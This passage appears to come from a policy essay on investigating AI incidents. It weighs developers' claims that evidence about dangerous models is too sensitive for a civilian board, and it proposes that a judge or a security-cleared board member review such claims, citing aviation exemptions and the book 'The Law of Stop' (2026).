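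Developers could object that some evidence is too sensitive for a civilian board, especially if the model can attack important computer systems or the test was for a defence agency. Sometimes they will be right. Aviation rules exempt military and intelligence agency aircraft from the duty to notify the NTSB, but the board still investigated the collision with the army helicopter. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that a company shouldn't be able to avoid scrutiny just by labelling material sensitive. A judge or a security-cleared board member could examine the claim and decide which investigators may see the evidence, while the rest of the investigation continued.
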